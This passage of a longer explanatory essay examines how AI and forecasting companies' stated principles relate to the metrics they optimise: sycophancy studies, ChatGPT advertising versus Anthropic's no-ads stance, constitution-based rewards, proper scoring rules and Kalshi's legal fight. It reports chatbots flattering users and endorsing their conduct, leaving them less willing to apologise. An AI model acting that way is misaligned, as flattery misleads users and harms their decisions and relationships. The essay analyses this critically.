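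In the main experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbots were sycophantic, but their advice moved people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push them apart. The advice also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Apparently the chatbots gave people enough useful information to outweigh the effect of the sycophancy.

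Personal conflicts may be different. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven models endorsed users' behavior 49 percentage points more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that selected models by approval and return would have favored the sycophantic model, which made reconciliation less likely.

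Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people rated chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable when the chatbots were instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Their comparison started from ordinary chatbots, which already flatter people, while Cheng's team compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to avoid sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's results fit both findings, because people rated the objective version lowest but liked the flattering versions no better than the baseline. Relying on user approval may therefore discourage companies from making their models much more sycophantic, but also from removing the sycophancy that is already there.

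Most sycophancy may not come from user approval, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three small open models. Most of it was already present when the models had learned only to predict text and imitate example replies, before they learned from preferences between answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

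Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' taste for flattery. They did not study OpenAI's models or a reward built from millions of people's reactions to a live product, so their results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation of the April update. But the results do suggest that a company could stop rewarding its model for thumbs-up ratings and still have a sycophantic assistant.

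## ChatGPT with advertising and Claude without it: written promises about engagement

In early 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published statements about advertising within weeks of each other. Both described their chatbots as helpful assistants, but OpenAI decided to show ads and Anthropic decided not to.

OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on January 16, 2026. It begins with the prospect of a "personal super-assistant" for everyone. OpenAI would test ads on American adults who used ChatGPT's free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, while its more expensive plans would have none. The post lists five principles. The first four are that advertising would help make AI more accessible, ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalization or pay to avoid ads. The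 fifth, "long-term value", includes the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that ads don't belong in a product meant for work and deep thinking. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to optimize for how long people use the product and "how often they return", although the most useful conversation might be a short one.

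OpenAI promises not to optimize ChatGPT for engagement metrics. Anthropic promises not to earn revenue from advertising in Claude, but its statement never says that the company doesn't optimize for engagement.

### Minutes and visits

OpenAI's promise covers time spent but not return visits, which the company publicly said in August 2025 that it tracked. OpenAI had also used daily return visits to help select the sycophantic April 2025 update.

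The omission matters because of where the ads go. A television channel can sell more advertising if people watch for longer, but ChatGPT's first ads appeared below its answers. OpenAI's chances to show them therefore depended on how many questions people asked, especially about things they might buy. Suppose one user spends an hour every Sunday revising a novel, while another asks a one-minute question about meals or shoes every morning. The second user spends only seven minutes a week with ChatGPT but gives advertisers seven good opportunities, while the first may give them none.

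OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about time and still earn more by getting people to come back. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to bring them back, but the promise would be more informative if it covered how OpenAI uses return visits.

### A billion-dollar advertising business

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9. In March, the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed the ads. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI measured trust.

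Accounts of the early revenue differ. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the American pilot had brought in over $100 million after six weeks. The Next Web (2026) describes the $100 million as an annualized rate, which would mean about $12 million in six weeks. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's later growth. If OpenAI had earned $100 million in six weeks, its annual rate would already have been close to $900 million and would have grown little in the months when it expanded abroad.

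At first OpenAI charged advertisers for each view. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that prices soon fell, and that a leaked sales document listed a thousand views for $15, a quarter of the launch price. OpenAI then let advertisers pay for clicks instead. By August 31 it had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualized revenue rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then, most campaigns used per-click pricing or aimed at outcomes such as purchases.

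A billion dollars a year is about one dollar for each of ChatGPT's billion-plus weekly users, although many of them never see ads. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. At that stage, persuading someone to subscribe was worth far more to OpenAI than showing an average user a few more ads.

Anthropic had warned that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI's advertising has expanded in size and form. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people talk to a business's own chatbot after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it announced picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). It also signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI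 Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. None of this shows that OpenAI changed what it trains ChatGPT to do.

The company has repeated some of its principles more often than others. The "Long-term value" section of the February post discusses how useful the ads could be but doesn't mention time spent. In the August post, the company again promises clear labels, independent answers, private conversations and user control, and again leaves out time spent. Both posts refer back to the original principles, so the company hasn't withdrawn the promise by omitting it.

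### What the advertising system optimizes

OpenAI chooses ads with software separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. The software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent the conversation's meaning, and uses them to find possible ads. A specially trained language model then reads the conversation and nominates candidates. After further checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, an auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

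*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that runs the ad auctions, whereas EconoTimes says a separate tool sets placement and price. Both accounts can be true if the model calls the tool.

The system's stated objective appears in a help page for advertisers, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. It selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. To do this, it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a common form of this auction, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score. Suppose that two advertisers compete for the space below a recipe, with invented figures:

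| Ad | Highest bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot sauce | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Car insurance | $5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The hot sauce ad wins despite its lower bid. Its maker pays only enough to stay ahead of the insurer, about $1.67 per click (1.5 ÷ 0.9). If the system gave both ads the same relevance score, the insurer would win.

Much therefore depends on how OpenAI measures relevance. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that in many conversations a click is "a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant", and that data on purchases and sign-ups helps the company match ads to people. Clicks are an imperfect proxy here, as they were on YouTube. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the ads attracted clicks at a reasonable rate but that "the problem came after the click".

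Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios. OpenAI also states on a help page, cited by TechInformed, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. Separate systems can stop an advertiser's bid from changing an answer, but they can't stop managers from considering advertising revenue when they choose which chat model to release. If two versions of ChatGPT were equally helpful but one led to more conversations about shopping, choosing that version would favor advertisers even if the systems stayed separate. OpenAI hasn't said in its posts about advertising whether its launch tests count ad revenue.

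Sponsored Agents further complicate the separation between ads and answers because the ad is itself a conversation. The promise that advertising doesn't influence "the answers ChatGPT gives you" doesn't clearly apply to answers from a business's agent. The Next Web had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content.

Critics raised the broader problem soon after the January announcement. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a language model's accuracy if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. It also expresses doubt that ChatGPT can reliably recognize the sensitive conversations in which OpenAI promised not to show ads. Gartner analyst Andrew Frank told Digiday that advertising in a product that gives advice creates a "dual-alignment problem", because the company has to keep users' trust while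 also serving advertisers.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended ads as a way to pay for wider access. The company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", she said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Ads may well let OpenAI offer more to people who pay nothing, but that doesn't answer the critics' concern about incentives, because the same ads could also reward frequent use.

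### Subscriptions and payment by usage

Anthropic advertised its decision to keep ads out of Claude during the Super Bowl. AIChief reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people". Anthropic does have a free version of Claude, and says it may consider cheaper subscriptions. It also acknowledges that its choice involves tradeoffs and that other companies could reasonably choose differently.

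Anthropic says in its statement that it earns money from "enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions", and claims that "Claude’s only incentive is to give a helpful answer". A stronger objection is that, although refusing ads removes advertisers' influence, both kinds of income can still reward a company for getting people to use its product more.

An AI company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and pays for more computing, but it gains when the subscriber renews. It could use messages or active days as a stand-in for retention, as Netflix did with viewing time in its launch tests.

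Anthropic also charges many developers by the amount of text Claude reads and writes. If Claude needs three attempts of similar length to fix a program, the developer may pay about three times as much as for one. Making the model less efficient could therefore raise revenue in the short term. This incentive is weaker where businesses measure results carefully, because they can compare the cost of completed tasks and switch to a competitor. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and usage-based access, so it has these incentives as well as those from advertising.

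Revenue explains the companies' decisions about as well as their self-descriptions do. Anthropic already earned its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up only potential income by refusing ads. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI projected it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to make a profit in 2030. OpenAI had begun preparing to sell ads in 2025, before it called ChatGPT a super-assistant in the January post.

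Anthropic also allows that it may need to revisit its approach, and promises only to be "transparent about our reasons for doing so" if it does.

### How a written principle becomes a score

Companies can also write down how a model should behave and use the document in training. This is the most direct way for a company's words to shape a training objective. Anthropic says Claude's constitution "guides how we train the model". OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

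Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. The constitution says that commercial success supports Anthropic's mission, but that the company doesn't want Claude to value that success for its own sake.

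By late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the company's models from treating revenue or upselling as goals in themselves. It also required them to support people's ties to the wider world and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Engineers could train a model to follow the principle that an assistant shouldn't prolong a conversation unless the user benefits. They would first collect requests where the principle matters, and the model would write two replies to each. If a user asks how to unblock a sink, reply A might explain what to do and stop. Reply B might give the same explanation, then add, "Want to know the one mistake that ruins most kitchen drains?"

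A judge, often another language model, reads the principle and both replies. It estimates the probability that A follows the principle better. If that probability is 0.9, a reward model can learn scores that match it, using the same formula that turns people's choices between two answers into scores:

r_A − r_B = log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

Reinforcement learning then makes replies like A more likely. With enough examples, the chatbot learns to leave out the teasing question even when nobody shows it the principle.

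Anthropic's researchers published a method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model judged which of two replies was better, using one of 16 written principles for each pair. The principles dealt with harmful content, while the training data for helpfulness still came from people's choices. When Anthropic released the 2026 constitution, it said that Claude uses the document to create training examples and rank possible replies. OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It gives a judge model the relevant safety rules and uses the judge's scores as a reward.

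Other rewards can outweigh a principle. Suppose that 60% of users prefer reply B because the extra question sounds interesting. By the same formula, their choices give B an advantage of about 0.4 on user approval. If the total reward is the principle's score plus w times the approval score, A scores higher until w reaches about 5.4. But if the principle is vague and the judge favors A with probability only 0.6, B scores higher once w exceeds 1. The result therefore depends on both the principle's wording and the weight the company gives to other rewards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes these reward weights.

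These documents also govern what a model does in a conversation, not how managers choose between finished models. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. Similarly, a constitution that forbids Claude to seek engagement wouldn't stop Anthropic from choosing the version of Claude that people used most.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Because the draft came first, outsiders can compare its wording with the behavior of models Microsoft trains later. For most products, outsiders have to work out afterwards whether the description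 or the objective came first.

### Checking the promises

The outside checks OpenAI has announced concern advertisers' interests. Two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, will help test whether ads appear beside suitable conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). MediaPost's report is also about the relevance of ads. These checks would not show whether OpenAI optimizes ChatGPT for time spent.

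Researchers could test part of the promise about independent answers without OpenAI's help. They could ask the same questions before, during and after a company's advertising campaign, and count how often ChatGPT recommends that company. They would need to repeat each question many times, use the same model throughout, and compare the results with those for similar companies that hadn't bought ads. A rise only during the campaign would be good evidence that the advertising influenced the answers.

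Comparing free accounts with ad-free ones would be less conclusive, because if OpenAI gave everybody the same model trained to favor shopping, the answers wouldn't differ.

The promise about time spent is harder for outsiders to check. Researchers could measure how often successive models end their replies with unnecessary questions, much as De Freitas and colleagues counted companion apps' responses to goodbyes. An increase would justify further investigation, but it wouldn't prove that OpenAI had rewarded longer sessions, since other training data can produce the same behavior.

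Internal records would provide better evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Rewarding a model for longer sessions would clearly break it, and so would choosing a chat model in a launch review because people spent more time with it. Rewarding a model when users return each day would not break the promise as written, although users might reasonably feel misled. Regulators can act against companies that make false claims, but OpenAI could argue in its defense that it promised nothing about visits.

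Anyone can see whether Anthropic has kept its promise not to show ads. Sponsored links in Claude would break it, as would paid product placements, though these would be harder to spot. If records showed that Anthropic selected models for active days or the number of messages, this would not break the no-ads promise, but it would contradict the company's claim that Claude's only incentive is to be helpful. It would also suggest that a company can refuse advertising and still adopt the metrics it blames on ads.

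## Forecasting platforms: accuracy, trading volume or profit

OpenAI and Anthropic can rarely tell whether a conversation with a chatbot helped the user. Forecasting platforms have an easier task because they can eventually check forecasts against what happened. But they still have to decide whether to reward accurate probabilities, profitable bets or heavy trading, and that choice may affect both the forecasts and the software they end up with.

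Metaculus describes itself on its website as "an online forecasting platform focusing on topics of global importance". Good Judgment sells forecasts by Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and collects its questions from people with decisions to make. Manifold presents itself as a social prediction game played with an invented currency. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket promotes its prices as a kind of news, a live estimate of what will happen, while Kalshi calls itself a federally regulated exchange.

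| Platform | Self-description | What users are rewarded for | What the platform reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | Accurate probabilities on many questions | Combined forecasts, accuracy scores |
| Good Judgment | Professional forecasting service | Accurate probabilities | Accuracy, often compared with markets |
| Manifold | Social game | Profit in play money | Prices, numbers of traders, profits |
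| Polymarket | Prediction market and news source | Profit in real money | Prices, trading volume, profits |
| Kalshi | Financial exchange | Profit in real money | Prices, trading volume |

An exchange's owner and its users make money in different ways. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) explains that Kalshi earns income from the transactions it handles. When two people trade a contract, one gains only if the other loses, but the exchange can collect a fee either way. Heavier trading may make a price more accurate by attracting informed traders, but it may also come from fans who enjoy betting on their team.

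These rewards are for people, so a leaderboard that ranks traders by profit doesn't show that the company trains its software to maximize profit. Claims about the platforms' algorithms need separate evidence.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

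The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Giving that outcome 100% scores 0, the maximum, and giving it 0% scores minus infinity, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If one person gave a 5% chance to an event that happened and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their log scores are −3.0 and −4.6.

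Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

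Counting correct answers lacks this property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both favor the likelier outcome, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

Calibration error is a separate measure of whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone who predicts the average rate of rain every day can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

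### One bet, two forecasters

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. One forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.95. Both think the contract is cheap, so each buys one and can expect to gain 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 dollars. Their profits are the same because they made the same trade, but the first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.27 (lower is better).

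The overconfident forecaster gets away with it because a single share is such a small bet. Now suppose that each of them stakes whatever fraction of their money would make it grow fastest in the long run, if their own forecast were right. For a contract priced at m, that fraction is

f = (p − m) / (1 − m),

a result known as the Kelly criterion. The first forecaster stakes 25% of their money and the second stakes 87.5%. A win multiplies a bettor's money by p/m, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). The expected growth, measured in logarithms, is therefore

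q log(p/m) + (1 − q) log[(1 − p)/(1 − m)],

which is exactly the forecaster's expected log score minus the market's. It comes to about +0.02 per bet for the first forecaster and −0.30 for the second. After ten such bets, with seven wins and three losses, the first would have turned $100 into $124. The second would have about $5 left.

Profit and accuracy can therefore agree if people bet in proportion to their stated confidence and profit is measured by long-run growth. Average profit is still misleading. The second forecaster's expected wealth rises by about 15% per bet, compared with 4% for the first, because a few people who bet this way would become very rich on long winning streaks, while most would go broke. A company that chose an AI trader by its average simulated profit could easily pick the overconfident one.

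The calculation also assumes no fees and enough sellers at the posted price. It measures accuracy relative to the market, so a forecaster who repeats an excellent market price will have an excellent log score but earn nothing.

### How the platforms combine forecasts and choose questions

On Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, the combined forecast is the price set by trading. Metaculus calculates its combined forecast, the Community Prediction, from users' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, as Metaculus explains in its analysis of a tournament for bots. For numeric questions, it averages users' probability distributions. Neither calculation requires training a model, so the Community Prediction has no learned objective, although staff can choose the formula and its weights with accuracy in mind.

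An older alternative, the Metaculus Prediction, gave more weight to users with good records. On one set of resolved yes-or-no questions it had a Brier score of 0.182, against 0.207 for the Community Prediction. On numeric questions it did slightly worse, with an error of 0.103 against 0.096 on a comparable scale, so weighting people by their past accuracy evidently doesn't help with every kind of question.

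A score meant to motivate Metaculus users once held back an improvement to the site's main product, its combined forecast. The Relative score compared each user with this forecast, called the Community Prediction. Metaculus considered upgrading the algorithm that combined forecasts but disliked the effect on Relative scores, presumably because a better combined forecast is harder to beat. It later adopted Peer scores, which compare users with one another, and said this gave it more freedom to change the algorithm.

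Another Metaculus leaderboard adds up users' scores across questions, so it rewards answering many of them accurately. When a user pointed out that people could copy the Community Prediction, Metaculus agreed that this would earn a high score. Copied forecasts can be very accurate, but they add no information to the Community Prediction. Hiding the Community Prediction for a period after a question opens reduces this problem.

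Feeds also determine which questions get forecasts at all. In published versions of Manifold's site code, a hand-written formula promotes questions with many recent traders, likes and comments and a lot of trading. Like the points in Facebook's old formula, these measures reward activity, regardless of whether the resulting probabilities are any good. That suits a social game but would suit a service for government planners much less, since an important question about grain shipments might attract only a dozen traders.

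Polymarket and Kalshi don't appear to publish equivalent ranking code. Visitors can sort markets by trading volume, but that doesn't show what the default selection is tuned for, or whether a trained model produces it.

### Training a language model to forecast

Researchers who train forecasting models usually do publish the objective. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with an open model of 14 billion parameters and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and asked for a probability. The reward was the Brier score with a minus sign in front:

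R = −(p − y)².

The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating a question would have let it learn the answer. Later runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

A proper scoring rule wasn't enough to prevent overconfidence. The researchers first used a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the answers' average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the model tries the answers 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 earns 0.01 more than 0.9. If it doesn't, 1.0 earns 0.19 less. On average, 0.9 earns more. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, however large the gap. Since 1.0 earns the higher reward nine times out of ten, training pushes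 the model toward certainty.

With the standard method and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They then added penalties for gibberish, for text in other languages and for missing explanations. The final reward therefore combined accuracy and readability, even though the paper's main formula includes only the Brier score.

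The best version took the median of seven forecasts. On 1,265 new questions its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Polymarket's prices did far better, at 0.151. But when the researchers simulated buying one share on every question, at a cent above the market price, the model made $52 on $433 spent, and o1 made $39.

A model can be less accurate than the market and still profit from one-share bets, because each bet depends only on whether the model's forecast is above or below the market price. The model's profit came almost entirely from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it worked no better than chance. The model would probably have lost money if it had sized its bets by the Kelly criterion, because its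 forecasts were much less accurate than the market's overall.

In the earlier example, a company that trained its model directly on one-share profits would reward forecasts of 0.7 and 0.95 equally. The model would learn which side to bet on, but the training wouldn't reward it for giving an accurate probability. That might be fine for a trading firm, but not for a platform that publishes probabilities as news.

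Other researchers have kept the Brier score and changed the information the model receives. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained on Polymarket questions with a reward of 1 − (p − y)². The training set includes only questions with at least $5,000 in trading and a price between 10% and 90%, to exclude those the crowd had effectively settled. The model doesn't see the market price during training, so it has to rely on research and its prior knowledge.

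Hiding the price matters because a model rewarded for accuracy will score very well by copying a good market. Rewarding it for beating the market's Brier score wouldn't solve this. The market's score on a question is the same whatever the model predicts, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast earns the most reward.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict events that haven't happened yet. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's predictions, and updates the model once the outcomes are known. The answers therefore can't have been in the training data, but the reward is delayed until the events resolve.

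The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding the Brier score to rewards for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration. Such results may not carry over to commercial use. The survey notes that the makers of one model trained on tens of thousands of news questions had not tested it with real money or in expert tournaments.

Commercial forecasters disclose less. Cassi AI, whose system is among the most accurate, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Torchcast combines commercial models with some it trained itself. When the companies described these systems to the Forecasting Research Institute, they didn't say whether the training reward was accuracy, profit or something else.

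### Benchmarks that score accuracy, returns or both

Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues built, measures both. It collects live events from Kalshi and gives every model the same news and market prices. To measure returns, it pretends to spend a dollar on whichever side of each market the model considers the better value, so a return of $1 breaks even. These results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025:

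| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market and better calibrated, but it would have lost nearly 6 cents on the dollar. Grok-4 had the second-best Brier score of these models but the worst return. A developer could reasonably choose Claude over Grok for a trading product, but Grok over Claude for a product that publishes probabilities.

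These models are now old, and 76% of the events were about sports. The researchers say the overall pattern held when they gave other categories more weight. They also found that several models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but market prices reflected late news faster than the models did. They excluded forecasts from the last three hours, which would mainly have tested who got the news first.

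Beating a heavily traded market is hard, and so is measuring the advantage. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which compares AI agents with market prices, estimates that even a good agent's advantage would be only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points, because prices in such markets are already close to calibrated.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores accuracy alone. It is a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as stock prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

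AI forecasters have improved quickly on ForecastBench. In late 2025, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. Four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the best AI's Brier score on those questions at 0.059, against 0.039 for superforecasters.

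Good Judgment disputes that this amounts to parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the comparison uses forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, when research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for the fall.

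Good Judgment also criticizes the questions on *ForecastBench*. One market question is whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, but a client is more likely to ask about an emerging risk with little data. The company's description of itself affects what it would count as accuracy. Two platforms can use the same Brier score but reward different skills if one has questions about World Cup goals and the other has questions about supply chains.

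Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and Good Judgment says nobody has checked whether the leading systems do something similar. The benchmark's public results give this worry some support, since 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions is an achievement, but it doesn't by itself show that a system has information the market price doesn't already reflect.

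In Metaculus's tournaments, ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots. The comparison therefore doesn't rely on old human forecasts, and the bots can't copy the professionals because they can't see their forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots, using log scores multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the outcome that occurred a probability about 1.22 times as high.

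In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead was 1.25 points. On December 1, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a summer lead of 0.26 points. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935), so the best bots are now about as accurate as the professionals in these tournaments. Individual experts still have a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every bot.

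Bots also compete in some of Metaculus's contests for the public. In August they held five of the top ten places in one of them, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

The scoring rule doesn't necessarily train these bots. Metaculus builds some of its own by giving commercial language models a news summary and a prompt. In the prompt, it describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus then scores the answers without changing the model's parameters. However, the tournament ranks entries by total points, which gives people who build bots a reason to have them answer as many questions as possible.

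### Exchange or gambling site?

Kalshi, an app people use to bet on events such as football games, describes itself as an exchange, and that description is now the subject of a large legal dispute. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates under federal law, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply. Federal law counts some contracts as swaps if they concern events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and the courts disagree about whether the result of a game qualifies.

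In April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Kalshi and upheld an order against New Jersey's regulators (*Kalshi Win in New Jersey Fight Hailed as Big Victory Over States*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit ruled unanimously that sports contracts are not swaps and that states can enforce their gambling laws against them (O'Boyle, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Against Kalshi Sets Stage For Supreme Court Showdown*, 2026). New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take up the question in September. Thirty-nine states, the National Football League and a Native American tribe support its request (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026).

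Vladeck writes that by November three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending before the Supreme Court. In late October Utah had also charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

The CFTC has been writing rules that treat these contracts as financial products. From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts much as they report futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On December 4 the agency also approved a rule titled "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations" (Newsroom America, 2026, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*). It amends the regulation covering contracts on activities such as war, terrorism and gaming.

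The outcome will affect what the platforms can promote. If sports contracts are swaps, Kalshi can advertise them nationally, including in states such as Utah that ban sports betting. Vladeck remarks that anyone who has seen television ads recently has probably seen one of Kalshi's. If sports contracts are bets, states could ban them or require licenses and taxes. In states that don't allow sports betting, Kalshi would then have more reason to promote contracts on inflation, elections or the weather.

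Being called an exchange therefore helps Kalshi, much as being called an entertainment company helped Meta in its antitrust case. The label also fits an emphasis on trading volume, which exchanges commonly report. But volume can bring in fees, so a company that simply wanted more fees would emphasize it too, whatever it called itself. If Kalshi uses a trained model to choose which contracts people see, its launch tests would show whether the company values an inflation contract with an informative price as much as a heavily traded contract on Sunday's game.

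## How firms settle on a metric, and whether the description comes first

Outsiders rarely see a company choose a metric, but Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017, joining its projects and conducting more than 50 interviews with colleagues. One project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected details from people who wanted car loans but had poor credit or short credit histories. CarCorp sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

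### What counts as a good lead

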